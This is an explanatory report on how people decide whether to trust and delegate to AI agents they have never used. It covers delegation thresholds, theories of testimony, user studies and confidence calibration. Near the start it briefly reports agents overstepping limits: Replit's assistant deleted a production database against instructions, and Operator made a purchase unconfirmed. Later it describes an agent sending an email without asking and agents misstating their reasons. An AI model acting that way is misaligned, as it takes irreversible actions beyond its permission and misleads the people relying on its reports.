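# How people decide whether to believe an AI agent that has no track record

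## Trust, reliance and the decision to delegate

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks and reports back on what it did. Unlike a chatbot, which only answers questions, it may browse the web, edit files, run code or send messages, often over many steps. Someone using an agent for the first time has no earlier results to judge it by. They have to decide whether to give it a task, and later whether to believe its report.

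A mistaken decision to delegate can do serious damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions two failures by agents that internal assessments had rated as capable. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

People misjudged how much to trust automatic systems before AI agents existed. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with such systems, begins with examples. Pilots who trusted their autopilot did not take over while it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic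 controllers, which undermined the benefits the controllers could have brought.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose by it. Reliance is the act of using the agent's output, whether or not she trusts the agent.

In one account, beliefs about a system shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes the intention to rely, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances allow. An accountant with an hour left before a filing deadline may expect an AI agent to get some entries wrong but hand it the ledger anyway, relying on it despite distrusting it. Her colleague may think the agent excellent but still do the job himself because explaining the task would take longer. *Trust Us*, an analysis of the field's two most cited definitions, adds a step in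 which people weigh their attitude against the risk they perceive before they form the intention.

Like the accountant, some software developers appear to use AI tools they distrust. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that, among more than 49,000 developers surveyed, use of AI tools was rising while trust in them fell. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 47.1% used such tools daily and another 17.7% weekly, yet 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and only 33% trusted it. If the same people answered both questions, at least one in ten used AI every week while distrusting it. The survey shows a gap between trust and reliance for AI tools in general, but it did not measure that gap for agents.

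*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar split in a cross-cultural experiment. Participants said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. So asking people how much they trust an agent and observing what they do with its output can give different results for the same people.

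### Delegation and calibrated trust

Delegation goes further than reliance. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines it as the transfer of authority to carry out a task. A user who tells an agent to book a trip has delegated, whereas one who asks for three itineraries and picks one has only consulted it. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) treat a task as delegated when the agent's output stands without revision. Here, delegation means that the user hands over the task and the result stands unless someone steps in.

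Trust is calibrated when it matches the agent's actual reliability. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also ask how closely a person's trust follows differences in reliability between tasks, which an average can hide. Suppose an agent gets nine in ten invoices right and four in ten contract reviews. A user who expects it to get two in three right for either kind of job is about right on average, but trusts it too little with invoices and too much with contract reviews.

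Many philosophers would object to using the word "trust" for AI. Most of them think trust is reliance plus some extra factor. For Annette Baier, that factor is the possibility of betrayal, which is absent when someone relies on an alarm clock and it breaks (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Trust*). *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) concludes that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot bear responsibility. The paper adds that talk of trusting AI diverts responsibility from the companies that build and use it. *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) similarly argues that the word "honesty" applies only to systems that it is appropriate to treat as persons.

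The objection may well be right about friendship and promises, but it leaves open how people behave toward AI systems. Everett and colleagues cite a preprint in which participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon". In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) take a functional view, on which an agent that reliably avoids false statements and admits its limits does the job of an honest adviser regardless of its inner states. From here on, this report uses "trust" in Lee and See's sense, to mean an expectation about performance that implies nothing about goodwill. Ryan would call that a form of reliance, but under either name the expectation can be too high or too low.

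### Three kinds of claim

An agent's messages can mix claims that need different kinds of evidence. "Your supplier's contract runs out in March" is about the world. "I can move your records to the new system without losing any" is about the agent's own ability. "I ran all the tests and they passed" is about work it has done.

The user can check the claim about the contract by reading the contract. She can usually check the claim about tests against a log of the commands the agent ran, if she knows where to find the log and how to read it. The claim about ability is harder to check because no document contains the answer. She can let the agent try the task, but by then she has already delegated it, and a single success is weak evidence of how likely the agent is to succeed.

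An agent that is accurate about one of three things, its subject, its own abilities or what it has done, may still be wrong about the others. Marchal and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, note that models with broad factual knowledge often misjudge where that knowledge ends. An agent could likewise know a great deal about databases, be right that it can move a set of records, and still report a test that it never ran.

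### When delegating pays

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) uses a simple model to work out how much trust a user needs before she hands over a task. A finished task is worth r to her. She can do it herself with effort e and always succeed, or she can pay the agent c, which is less than e, and accept that it may fail. Let p be her estimate of the agent's chance of success, based on everything she knows, including what the agent told her.

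Doing the task herself leaves her with r − e. Delegating leaves her with pr − c on average. Delegating is therefore better when pr − c > r − e, which rearranges to

p > 1 − (e − c)/r.

The fraction is the saving from delegation divided by the value of the task. If r = 100, e = 40 and c = 10, doing the task herself yields 60 and delegating it yields 100p − 10, so the two are equal at p = 0.70.

In this version a failure costs her the value of the task and the fee, and nothing else. Often it costs more. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, separate tasks by whether anyone can undo the effects: drafting an email is reversible, while sending one, deleting a database or executing a financial trade is not. If each failure does extra damage f, the average result of delegating becomes pr − (1 − p)f − c, and the condition becomes

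p > 1 − (e − c)/(r + f).

The threshold rises from 0.70 to 0.85 when f = 100, and to 0.95 when f = 500, because the saving is still 30 but the bad outcome is much worse.

The assumption that the user never fails matters too. If she would succeed only nine times in ten herself, and her failures do the same damage as the agent's, each threshold drops by 0.10. A user who cannot do the task at all, and whose alternative is to leave it undone, needs only p > (c + f)/(r + f), which is 0.10 when failure does no extra damage and 0.55 when f = 100. So an expert and a novice can believe exactly the same thing about an agent, and only the novice should delegate to it. (Both can also pay to check the result before using it, an option this rule leaves out.)

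Badly calibrated trust does harm when it puts the user's estimate of p on the wrong side of the threshold. In the case with no extra damage, a user who puts p at 0.95 when it is really 0.80 overtrusts the agent but loses nothing, since she should delegate either way. If she puts p at 0.80 when it is really 0.60, she delegates and gets 50 on average instead of the 60 she would get by doing the work herself. Distrust can lead to a larger loss. If she puts p at 0.65 when it is really 0.90, she does the work herself for 60 when delegating would have brought her 80 on average.

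Users don't formally calculate whether to delegate, but their decisions somewhat resemble such a calculation. Biswas and colleagues had 240 people decide, over 7,200 trials, whether to accept a simulated AI's output or act on their own. Their decisions depended mainly on how accurate they believed the AI was, and less on their confidence in themselves. Deciding well therefore depends mostly on estimating the AI's accuracy correctly.

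### What a track record would supply

A track record is an agent's observed results on tasks like the one at hand, so it is direct evidence about p. If the agent has handled 200 similar refunds and got 190 right, 0.95 is a sensible estimate of p, and the user has little need to consider how confident the agent sounds.

Records like that are hard to find. Developers replace their models quickly. The 15 models that Rabanser and colleagues tested came from three companies and appeared between early 2024 and mid-2026, and five were versions of Anthropic's Claude. Results from one version are only indirect evidence about its successor. An agent's surroundings also change as firms migrate databases and update the tools it calls.

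Tasks vary even more than versions do. The same system may check grammar well and plan travel badly, and Biswas and colleagues built their experiment around such differences. This variation is a bigger problem with agents than with older automation because agents accept vague instructions for almost any kind of work, so a user's tenth task may have little in common with the first nine.

Some results are never observed. In Arghal and colleagues' model, the user has to delegate to learn whether the agent would have succeeded. Even then, she may not be able to tell in practice. Tomašev and colleagues give open-ended research as an example of work whose outcome is difficult and costly to verify. If a literature search misses the most important paper, the user will probably count it as a success, and her own record of the agent's performance will be too favorable.

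Even with identical tasks and visible results, a record takes time to build. Suppose a user wants to rule out a success rate of 95% or less. If the true rate were exactly 95% and the tasks were independent, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.95ⁿ. For ten tasks that is about 60%, so a 95% agent would usually succeed at all ten. The chance first drops below 5%, the conventional cut-off in statistics, at 59 tasks (4.8%). A lower true rate would make such a run even less likely. One failure raises the requirement to 93 tasks.

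The same sum for other thresholds, with r = 100, e = 40 and c = 10 as before, gives:

| Extra damage from a failure (f) | Success rate needed to delegate | Clean tasks needed to rule out that rate or less |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 19 |
| 500 | 0.95 | 59 |
| 2,900 | 0.99 | 299 |

This standard is stricter than the delegation rule, which requires only that the user's best estimate exceed the threshold. A common way to model such estimates, which Biswas and colleagues also use, is to treat a person's starting belief as a number of imagined past successes and failures. Someone who starts with one of each reaches an estimate of 0.75 after two tasks without a failure, which is enough to delegate when failure does no extra damage. Exceeding 0.95 takes 19 tasks without a failure. These estimates depend heavily on the imagined results, and a more optimistic user would delegate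 with no evidence.

### Why a benchmark score is only a partial substitute

Developers and researchers publish new agents' scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. A benchmark can contain far more tasks than a new user could try. A high score is a good reason to raise p, but it is a worse guide to how the agent will do on a particular task.

An agent's score is usually an average from a single run, so it doesn't show whether the agent would solve the same tasks again. Imagine two agents that each score 90% on 100 tasks. One always solves the same 90 tasks and fails the other ten, while the other has a 90% chance of solving any task on each run. A user could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but with the second she faces the same risk of failure every time. Rabanser and colleagues measured consistency by running every task five times. Their measure would give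 the first agent 1 and the second 0.64. They found low consistency in all 15 models, with agents often failing to repeat a task they could solve.

They also reworded the instructions without changing the meaning, and many models did worse. A user who writes "end my plan" where the benchmark had "cancel my subscription" may therefore get a different success rate from the published one. Over the 24 months of model releases they covered, overall reliability by their measures improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. They used only two benchmarks, each with one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools. The product a user buys may well have a different scaffold, which is another reason the published rate may not apply.

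The benchmarks contain mistakes. An earlier audit of τ-bench, a simulation of customer service, found errors in 24 of its 50 original airline tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues compared results with and without the faulty tasks and found significantly higher accuracy on the clean set, so the full benchmark had understated what the agents could do. Benchmarks can also overstate an agent's ability, since an agent with web access may look up the answers.

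A score also counts every failure the same, whether the agent misformatted a date or deleted a file. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures may be useful as an assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable working alone. The delegation rule partly supports this. With the figures used above, a 90% success rate is high enough to delegate when a failure does 100 in extra damage, but too low when it does 500.

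## What people assume about an agent they have never used

A first-time user has to estimate an agent's chance of success with no track record and at best a benchmark score, so she relies on assumptions. People do this with strangers all the time. A visitor asks a passer-by where the station is and walks in the direction he points. This usually works, but philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what entitles the visitor to believe him.

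### Believing a stranger by default

Philosophers use "testimony" for anything one person tells another, in court or out of it. Most agree that it is an important source of knowledge, as Gelfert explains in *Testimony* (2018), but they disagree about how and when people learn from it.

Thomas Reid, a Scottish philosopher of the eighteenth century, held that a hearer may believe what people tell her unless she has a reason to doubt it. He thought that nature had given people two matching tendencies, one to tell the truth and one to believe others. The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady revived this position in a book of 1992. Neither of them put the case in exactly this form, but it comes down to three premises:

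1. Speakers are mostly sincere. They say what they believe, because telling the truth comes naturally, while lying takes effort and a motive.
2. Speakers are mostly competent on the things they assert. They talk about what they have seen or learned, and on other matters they tend to keep quiet or admit that they don't know.
3. Speakers pay a price for falsehood. Someone whom others catch lying, or talking carelessly, loses face and perhaps friends or customers.

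If all three hold, a hearer who believes a stranger without checking will usually be right. Coady also had an argument that doesn't depend on counting true and false statements. Children learn what words mean by hearing people use them correctly. If people's reports had no connection with the facts, nobody could learn the language, so in any community that has a language, many reports must be true.

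David Hume accepted something very close to the three premises. His essay on miracles mentions people's memory, their inclination to truth and their shame when caught in a falsehood. But he held that we know about these qualities only from experience, so a hearer's belief rests on her own past observation of how often reports match the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the modern version of this view, called reductionism. Under reductionism, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and she must have no undefeated reason to think the statement false.

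Coady objected that nobody could meet such a demand, because most of what a person would use to check a report, such as maps, dates and the names of things, also came from other people. Elizabeth Fricker, a British philosopher who agrees with Hume that a hearer needs reasons to believe a speaker, replied that the hearer need not establish that people in general are reliable. The hearer only has to judge whether this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject, by watching for signs of insincerity or incompetence. Fricker thinks a rule that let hearers skip this step would permit gullibility.

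### The three premises and an AI agent

Sincerity means saying what one believes. As with honesty, a user can set aside whether an agent has beliefs and ask only that its reports match what it did and why. Reid expected sincerity from people because of human nature, which gives the user no reason to expect it from an agent. An agent's wording comes from training, and part of that training typically rewards answers people approve of.

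Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers who regularly hand work to coding agents. One estimated that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions 10% of the time, and sounded just as confident when it did. An agent that is right the other 90% of the time is still worth listening to. But the developer knew the figure only from the experience of working with the agent, which Hume said a hearer would need.

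The premise about competence depends on people tending to stay quiet about what they don't know. A stranger at a bus stop who says the last bus has gone presumably saw it go, and otherwise would probably have said nothing. An agent will attempt almost any request, and its answer reads about equally well whether or not it does that task reliably. Users therefore can't infer much about its competence from the fact that it answered.

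An agent faces no consequences for saying something false, but its developer can lose customers or be sued. This is a reason to expect fairly good average results from a large company's product. But customers only react to errors they notice. A developer loses nothing when an agent misses a clause in a contract and the user never finds out, so the threat of lost business gives users the least assurance about the claims that are hardest to check.

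Reid's followers could still let a new user believe an agent at first, unless she has reason to doubt it. Anyone who knows the facts above has such a reason, and Reid and Hume would both advise her to look for evidence about the particular agent. They disagree only about the user who has never considered those facts. Hume's demand for evidence is unusually hard to meet here, because nearly everything a newcomer knows about an agent is itself testimony, such as the developer's description, a news story or a colleague's recommendation.

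### What a novice can go on

Alvin Goldman, an American philosopher, took up a similar problem about people. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should choose between two experts who disagree about something she cannot judge herself. He listed five kinds of evidence open to her:

- the arguments that each expert gives and how well each answers the other
- whether further experts agree with one side
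- what people qualified to appraise experts think of them, including the credentials they have awarded
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records.

Goldman thought the track record might be the best of these, because a novice can often check a prediction she couldn't have made herself. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer said it would.

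Without a track record, a novice has to rely on other kinds of evidence about an expert, and each has a weakness when the expert is an AI agent. She can't assess an argument whose premises she doesn't understand, so she has to go by how well the speaker handles objections. But language models can produce a fluent rebuttal of almost any objection, so fluency is weak evidence. Agreement counts only to the extent that the parties reached their views independently, and two agents may share a model or much of their training data. Benchmark results and certificates are appraisals by others, but they rarely cover the task she has in mind. The interests involved are easier to work out. She knows that the developer wants her to keep using the product and that a shopping agent may earn a commission, but from this she can infer only in which direction the agent might mislead her, not how often.

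Using these kinds of evidence well also takes some expertise, even when judging human experts. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis may also be unable to distinguish a respected medical board from one with an impressive name. The law does much of this sorting for her before she sees a doctor, but a person choosing an agent usually has to do it herself.

Goldman's layperson can compare two experts, but a new user often has only one agent and hears no objections to what it says unless she looks for them.

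### Expectations carried over from another task

Neither Hume's test nor Goldman's list describes what people actually do. Biswas and colleagues designed the delegation experiment mentioned earlier to find out what people expect of an AI system when they start using it for something new.

The study's 240 participants, all adults in the United States, did three jobs with the same simulated assistant: looking for grammar errors, planning a one-day trip and answering questions about pictures. The researchers had written the AI's answers in advance so that it was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. Each job had ten rounds, and the jobs came in random order.

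Before each job, participants estimated the chance, from 0 to 100, that the AI would get the next answer right. They also said what their estimate would be after one correct answer and after one wrong one, which let the researchers work out how firmly they held the first estimate. In every round, they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer next to the correct one and gave a new estimate.

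Participants' estimates partly carried over from one job to the next. Those who finished one job with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher in the main analysis, and about 4 in a simpler one. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational, since the jobs were unrelated. That seems too strict, because someone who has just watched a system get nine out of ten picture questions right has learned a little about how good it is in general, and it would be odd to ignore that.

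The figure of 3 to 4 points also probably overstates how much people carried over. Some people rate AI highly whatever the task, and they would produce the same correlation without having learned anything from the first one. When the researchers compared each participant only with themselves, the carry-over shrank to 0.4 points per 10, which they could not distinguish from zero. This comparison may understate the carry-over, because it uses only two starting estimates per person, and a participant who happens to start the second task high will also tend to finish it high.

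The random order of the jobs allows a better test, because participants' personalities had no influence on how accurate the AI was in their first job. In an analysis in the paper's appendix, each extra 10 points of real accuracy in the earlier job raised the next starting estimate by about 0.9 points. So experience did carry over, but the effect was small. Someone who came from the 90% job would have started about 5 points higher than someone who came from the 30% job.

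Participants' existing attitudes seem to have mattered more. A questionnaire measured their general trust in automation on a five-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a starting estimate of the AI's accuracy that was 8.4 points higher. Among people with the same estimate, those with more general trust also tended to delegate more to the AI.

These participants used one assistant throughout, whereas a first-time user brings expectations from other systems. Biswas and colleagues describe two earlier experiments that are closer to that situation. Richardson, Sachin and Schecter found that one poorly performing algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis had people observe an AI that behaved harmfully. Participants then extended their distrust to AI systems in general, more strongly than people who had watched a human do the same.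 People may therefore distrust a new agent because of how another product behaved.

### How long a wrong first belief lasts

A poor first estimate would do little harm if people corrected it quickly. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives a speed to compare them with. If a user's starting estimate again counts as n₀ imagined past results, the t-th result she actually sees should move her estimate m by

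(f − m)/(n₀ + t),

where f is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. The more results she has behind her, imagined or real, the less each new one counts. Biswas and colleagues found that participants moved in the right direction but covered only 0.52 of this distance. With looser rules about which participants' answers to include, the figure was between 0.47 and 0.49.

The user in the earlier delegation example gains from delegating only if the agent succeeds more than 70% of the time. She has heard good things about it and starts with an estimate of 90%, as confident as if she had seen nine successes and one failure. The agent's real success rate is 60%. The table shows her estimates if results arrive at exactly that rate, first when she makes the full Bayesian update each time, and then when she makes only half of it.

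| Results seen | Estimate with full steps | Estimate with half steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 40 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 80 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

With full steps she reaches the point of indifference after 20 tasks. With half steps it takes her about 82. Each task she delegates in the meantime costs her 10 on average, so her mistake costs roughly 800 in all instead of 200. (The experiment followed people for only ten results per job, so the later rows assume that they would go on revising at half speed.)

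The example also assumes that she sees every failure. If she misses some, her estimate will fall more slowly still, or even rise.

Underestimating a new agent can be worse than overestimating it, because a user who overestimates it tends to delegate and so sees some of its mistakes. Participants in the experiment saw the AI's answer in every round, even when they had answered themselves, but a real user usually has to delegate to learn anything. If she expects the agent to succeed 50% of the time and won't delegate below 70%, she may never find out that it succeeds 90% of the time.

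### Trusting an agent where one knows least

How well users can notice an agent's failures depends on what they know about the subject, and some people rely on agents in areas they barely know. Several developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 described doing this. One said they usually trusted the model when working with an unfamiliar code library. Another had released a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier. They had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", but admitted they were no judge of Go.

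Dhanorkar and colleagues call this trust by necessity. They interviewed 17 people, 12 of them at one company, and didn't measure trust, so their study can't establish the stronger claim that people trust agents most where they know least. Some of what they describe may be reliance without much trust, as with the developer who had no better option when working with an unfamiliar library.

Delegating is not always a mistake, since a novice can gain from using an agent whose success rate would be too low to help an expert. Consistent with this, Biswas and colleagues found that among participants with the same opinion of the AI, those who were less sure of their own ability handed more rounds over to it.

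An experienced Go programmer who delegates a feature will spot some of the bad code and lower her opinion of the agent, while a beginner will just see a program that runs. The beginner may have been right to delegate, but afterwards she will think the results are better than they are, and she will bring that impression to the next task, where the stakes may be higher.

The developers did not always defer to the agent. One who worked on software that other teams depended on read and approved every line, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. How closely they checked seems to have depended on how serious an error would be, as well as on what they knew.

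Distrust of the human alternatives may also push people toward AI. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whom they would turn to in 30 situations, from finding out when someone invented the light bulb to wanting revenge. The students chose an adult in 35% of cases and an AI chatbot in 28%, mostly for factual questions. Those who reported less trust in priests, peers and adults chose AI more often. The sample was small and nobody received any advice, so this is only weak evidence that people may choose an AI because they have a low opinion of the people available, even if they don't think highly of the AI.

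### Expecting competence and giving permission

The developers had used agents for some time. *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied 20 computer science students who had all used ChatGPT but had little experience of agents. None had tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages.

Before using the agent, 15 of the 20 participants worried about security or unintended actions, 14 about privacy and 13 about accuracy. Yet all but one expected it to be moderately or very useful. They then used it for five everyday tasks and rated each on scales from 1 to 5.

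| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Every student remarked that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email but still thought it should have shown the draft first. The assignment check had higher stakes, since a mistake could have meant submitting the wrong file for a grade, but the student did the last step herself.

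Pochampally and colleagues conclude that trust falls when an action is irreversible and other people will see it. They acknowledge that the email differed from the other tasks in several ways at once. One difference, shown in the table, is that students thought the agent had done the email less well, so part of the drop in trust may be a response to a worse result. A worse result does not explain as easily why students wanted the agent to ask for approval, because they rated the schedule only a little higher than the email for success, yet few of them wanted the agent to ask before making it.

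This seems to conflict with the carry-over experiment. The students judged each job separately, but people in that experiment seemed to apply one general opinion of an AI to different jobs. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that both can be true, because people may carry over a general sense of an agent's competence but decide case by case what it may do without asking. The delegation rule would lead to the same behavior, because the threshold is higher for an email that can't be unsent, even if the user's estimate of the agent doesn't change. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by measuring both judgments in the same people.

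The students also gave their ratings after each task, so the ratings reflect both what they had assumed and what they had just seen. Their worries beforehand are better evidence of what they first assumed. Afterwards, 14 of the 20 called OpenClaw more capable than an ordinary chatbot and 18 called it riskier.

### Introductions and initial distrust

The words developers use to introduce an agent may have little effect on whether new users trust it. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025), 280 Italian participants read one of three texts: a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities, or a recipe for tiramisu. They then imagined using AI systems in six situations and rated their trust. The text made almost no difference, and those who had read about AI trusted the systems no more than those who had read the recipe.

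Trust did depend on what the system was for. Participants trusted AI most in insurance, less in medicine and least in personal relationships. They also trusted systems that recommend things more than systems that generate them, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

Other experiments have found that introductions do have an effect. Guidi and colleagues cite one by Pataranutaporn and others, in which giving people different beliefs about an AI's inner motives changed how trustworthy, empathetic and effective it seemed to them. Biswas and colleagues cite another, by Khadpe and others, in which the metaphor used to describe an AI affected what people expected of it and how they behaved toward it. The most likely reason for the difference is that these introductions described the system people were judging, whereas a history of AI is background. If so, "this agent works like an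 experienced paralegal" could change a user's first estimate where a page on how language models developed would not. No study has directly compared these two kinds of introduction.

Many people begin from distrust. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 American adults read short news items in March and April 2024. Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific advances in the same three areas, and all said how far they trusted each advance. Trust in the AI items was lower everywhere, by 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in linguistics and 1.22 in dating. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average, so the last of these is a very large gap.)

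However, the pairs of items were not equivalent. In dating, one group read about chatbots as romantic partners and the other about the brain chemistry of love. A reader could dislike the idea of a chatbot girlfriend without distrusting AI in general. The medical items, an AI that detects cervical cancer and an mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer, were a better match, and the gap was smallest there. The study was also about news of inventions, not agents that anyone was going to use. Still, in a sample chosen to represent the adult population, Nikolova and Angrisani found that Americans, like the Italian participants, were warier of AI in love than in medicine.

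Knowing more about AI doesn't have a consistent effect either. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who scored higher on AI literacy expected the system to be slightly more accurate, but Guidi and colleagues found that people with greater awareness of AI trusted it slightly less. The two teams used different questionnaires in different countries, which may explain the difference. It would be unwise to assume that teaching people about AI will raise or lower their first estimates.

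### New and experienced users of Claude Code

The findings above come from experiments and interviews. Early in 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of how people use agents in practice, based on millions of interactions, many of them with its coding agent Claude Code. Users of Claude Code could approve each action or turn on auto-approve, which let the agent proceed without asking. According to jc-aiwiki, a wiki that summarizes the analysis, use of auto-approve rose from about 20% among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% among those with 750 or more. The rate at which people interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%.

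Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets the increases in auto-approval and interruptions as a sign that users learn when to step in. That may be right, but a simpler explanation for the increase in interruptions is that users who turn on auto-approve can no longer stop the agent by refusing its next action, so they have to interrupt it.

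It is also unclear how much of the rise in auto-approve reflects growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default, and Anthropic warns that some people may have been changing the default to match preferences they already had (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, reprinted by The Greek Courier, 2026). Selection could explain some of the rise too, because people who were disappointed with the agent in their first few weeks are unlikely to have reached 750 sessions. The experienced group would then look more trusting than the new one even if no individual had changed.

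For the same reason, new users' working without auto-approve about 80% of the time is poor evidence that they are cautious. Many may never have opened the settings. Approving an action by hand doesn't require much thought, either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the individual actions Claude Code asked about. Most of those were probably harmless, but the company suspects that many people were clicking without reading. When the agent presented a whole plan instead, users rejected it 39% of the time.

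Since August 14, 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started by default in a mode where an automated check reviews each action instead of the user, so the earlier figures describe a product that worked differently. A beginner on one of these plans now gives the agent considerable freedom from her first session, whatever she assumes about it.

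## Stated confidence and how people read it

A new user can judge an agent by its answers as well as by her assumptions. An answer may express confidence as a number ("I'm 90% sure"), in words such as "I think" or "definitely", or not at all. How much stated confidence helps her depends on how well it matches the agent's results and how she interprets it.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. For example, a calibrated agent is right on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An agent can be perfectly calibrated and still have no discrimination.

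Take two agents that each get 80 of 100 tasks right:

| Agent | Stated confidence | Tasks | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 100 | 80 |
| B | 95% | 80 | 76 |
| B | 20% | 20 | 4 |

Both agents are calibrated, but A states the same confidence whether it is about to succeed or fail, so the user can't tell which tasks to take over. Sixteen of B's 20 failures are on tasks where it states 20% confidence, and the user can do those tasks herself.

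The delegation rule shows how much this difference is worth. With the earlier figures (a task worth 100, effort of 40 and a fee of 10), the user's threshold is 0.70. Suppose each agent states its confidence before it starts. She gives A every task and gets 70 on average. With B, she delegates the 80 promising tasks, does the other 20 herself and gets 80 on average. If each failure also does 100 in damage, the threshold rises to 0.85. A's confidence is then below the threshold on every task, so she does all the work herself and gets 60. With B, she still delegates the 80 promising tasks and averages 76.

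Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error. They group answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A and B both score zero. An agent that said "95%" on every task and got 80% right would score 0.15. Researchers measure discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of all pairings of a right answer with a wrong one in which the right answer had the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. A scores 0.5, the same as guessing, and B scores 0.875.

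Someone who has used an agent for months can rely on discrimination alone. If the agent gives 60% confidence on tasks it nearly always gets right and 50% on tasks it usually gets wrong, she will learn that 60% is a good sign. A first-time user also needs calibration, because she would take both numbers literally and delegate neither kind of task.

### What readers infer from an explanation

Language models can have a fairly good internal measure of their own reliability that users never see. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how much of this information reaches readers. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all far behind current models, so their findings about the models are out of date, though readers have probably changed less.

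A language model assigns a probability to each word or letter it might write next. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For trivia questions, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true". The model also wrote an explanation of each answer. The participants, 301 American adults, each judged 40 questions. They read the question and the explanation, but not the probability, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

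In the first experiment, 122 participants read explanations that the models had written without special instructions. In the second, the researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or not sure, and 179 other participants read the resulting explanations. The last column below covers only the cases in the second experiment where the wording matched the model's internal confidence.

| Model | Measure | Internal confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
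|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Calibration error | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| GPT-3.5 | Discrimination | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| PaLM 2 | Calibration error | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| PaLM 2 | Discrimination | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o | Calibration error | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| GPT-4o | Discrimination | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With the default wording, readers were only a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the models' internal probabilities separated them fairly well. Readers who thought they knew a subject did no better than the rest. On the multiple-choice questions, readers overestimated how often the models were right.

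Some of this overestimation may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of the model's internal confidence, which made the set harder than usual. GPT-4o got 85% of a large trivia sample right, but only 63% of the questions participants saw. Someone who expected its usual accuracy would have guessed too high without misreading anything. This can't explain much of the gap for PaLM 2, though, because its accuracy was about the same on the chosen questions as on the full set.

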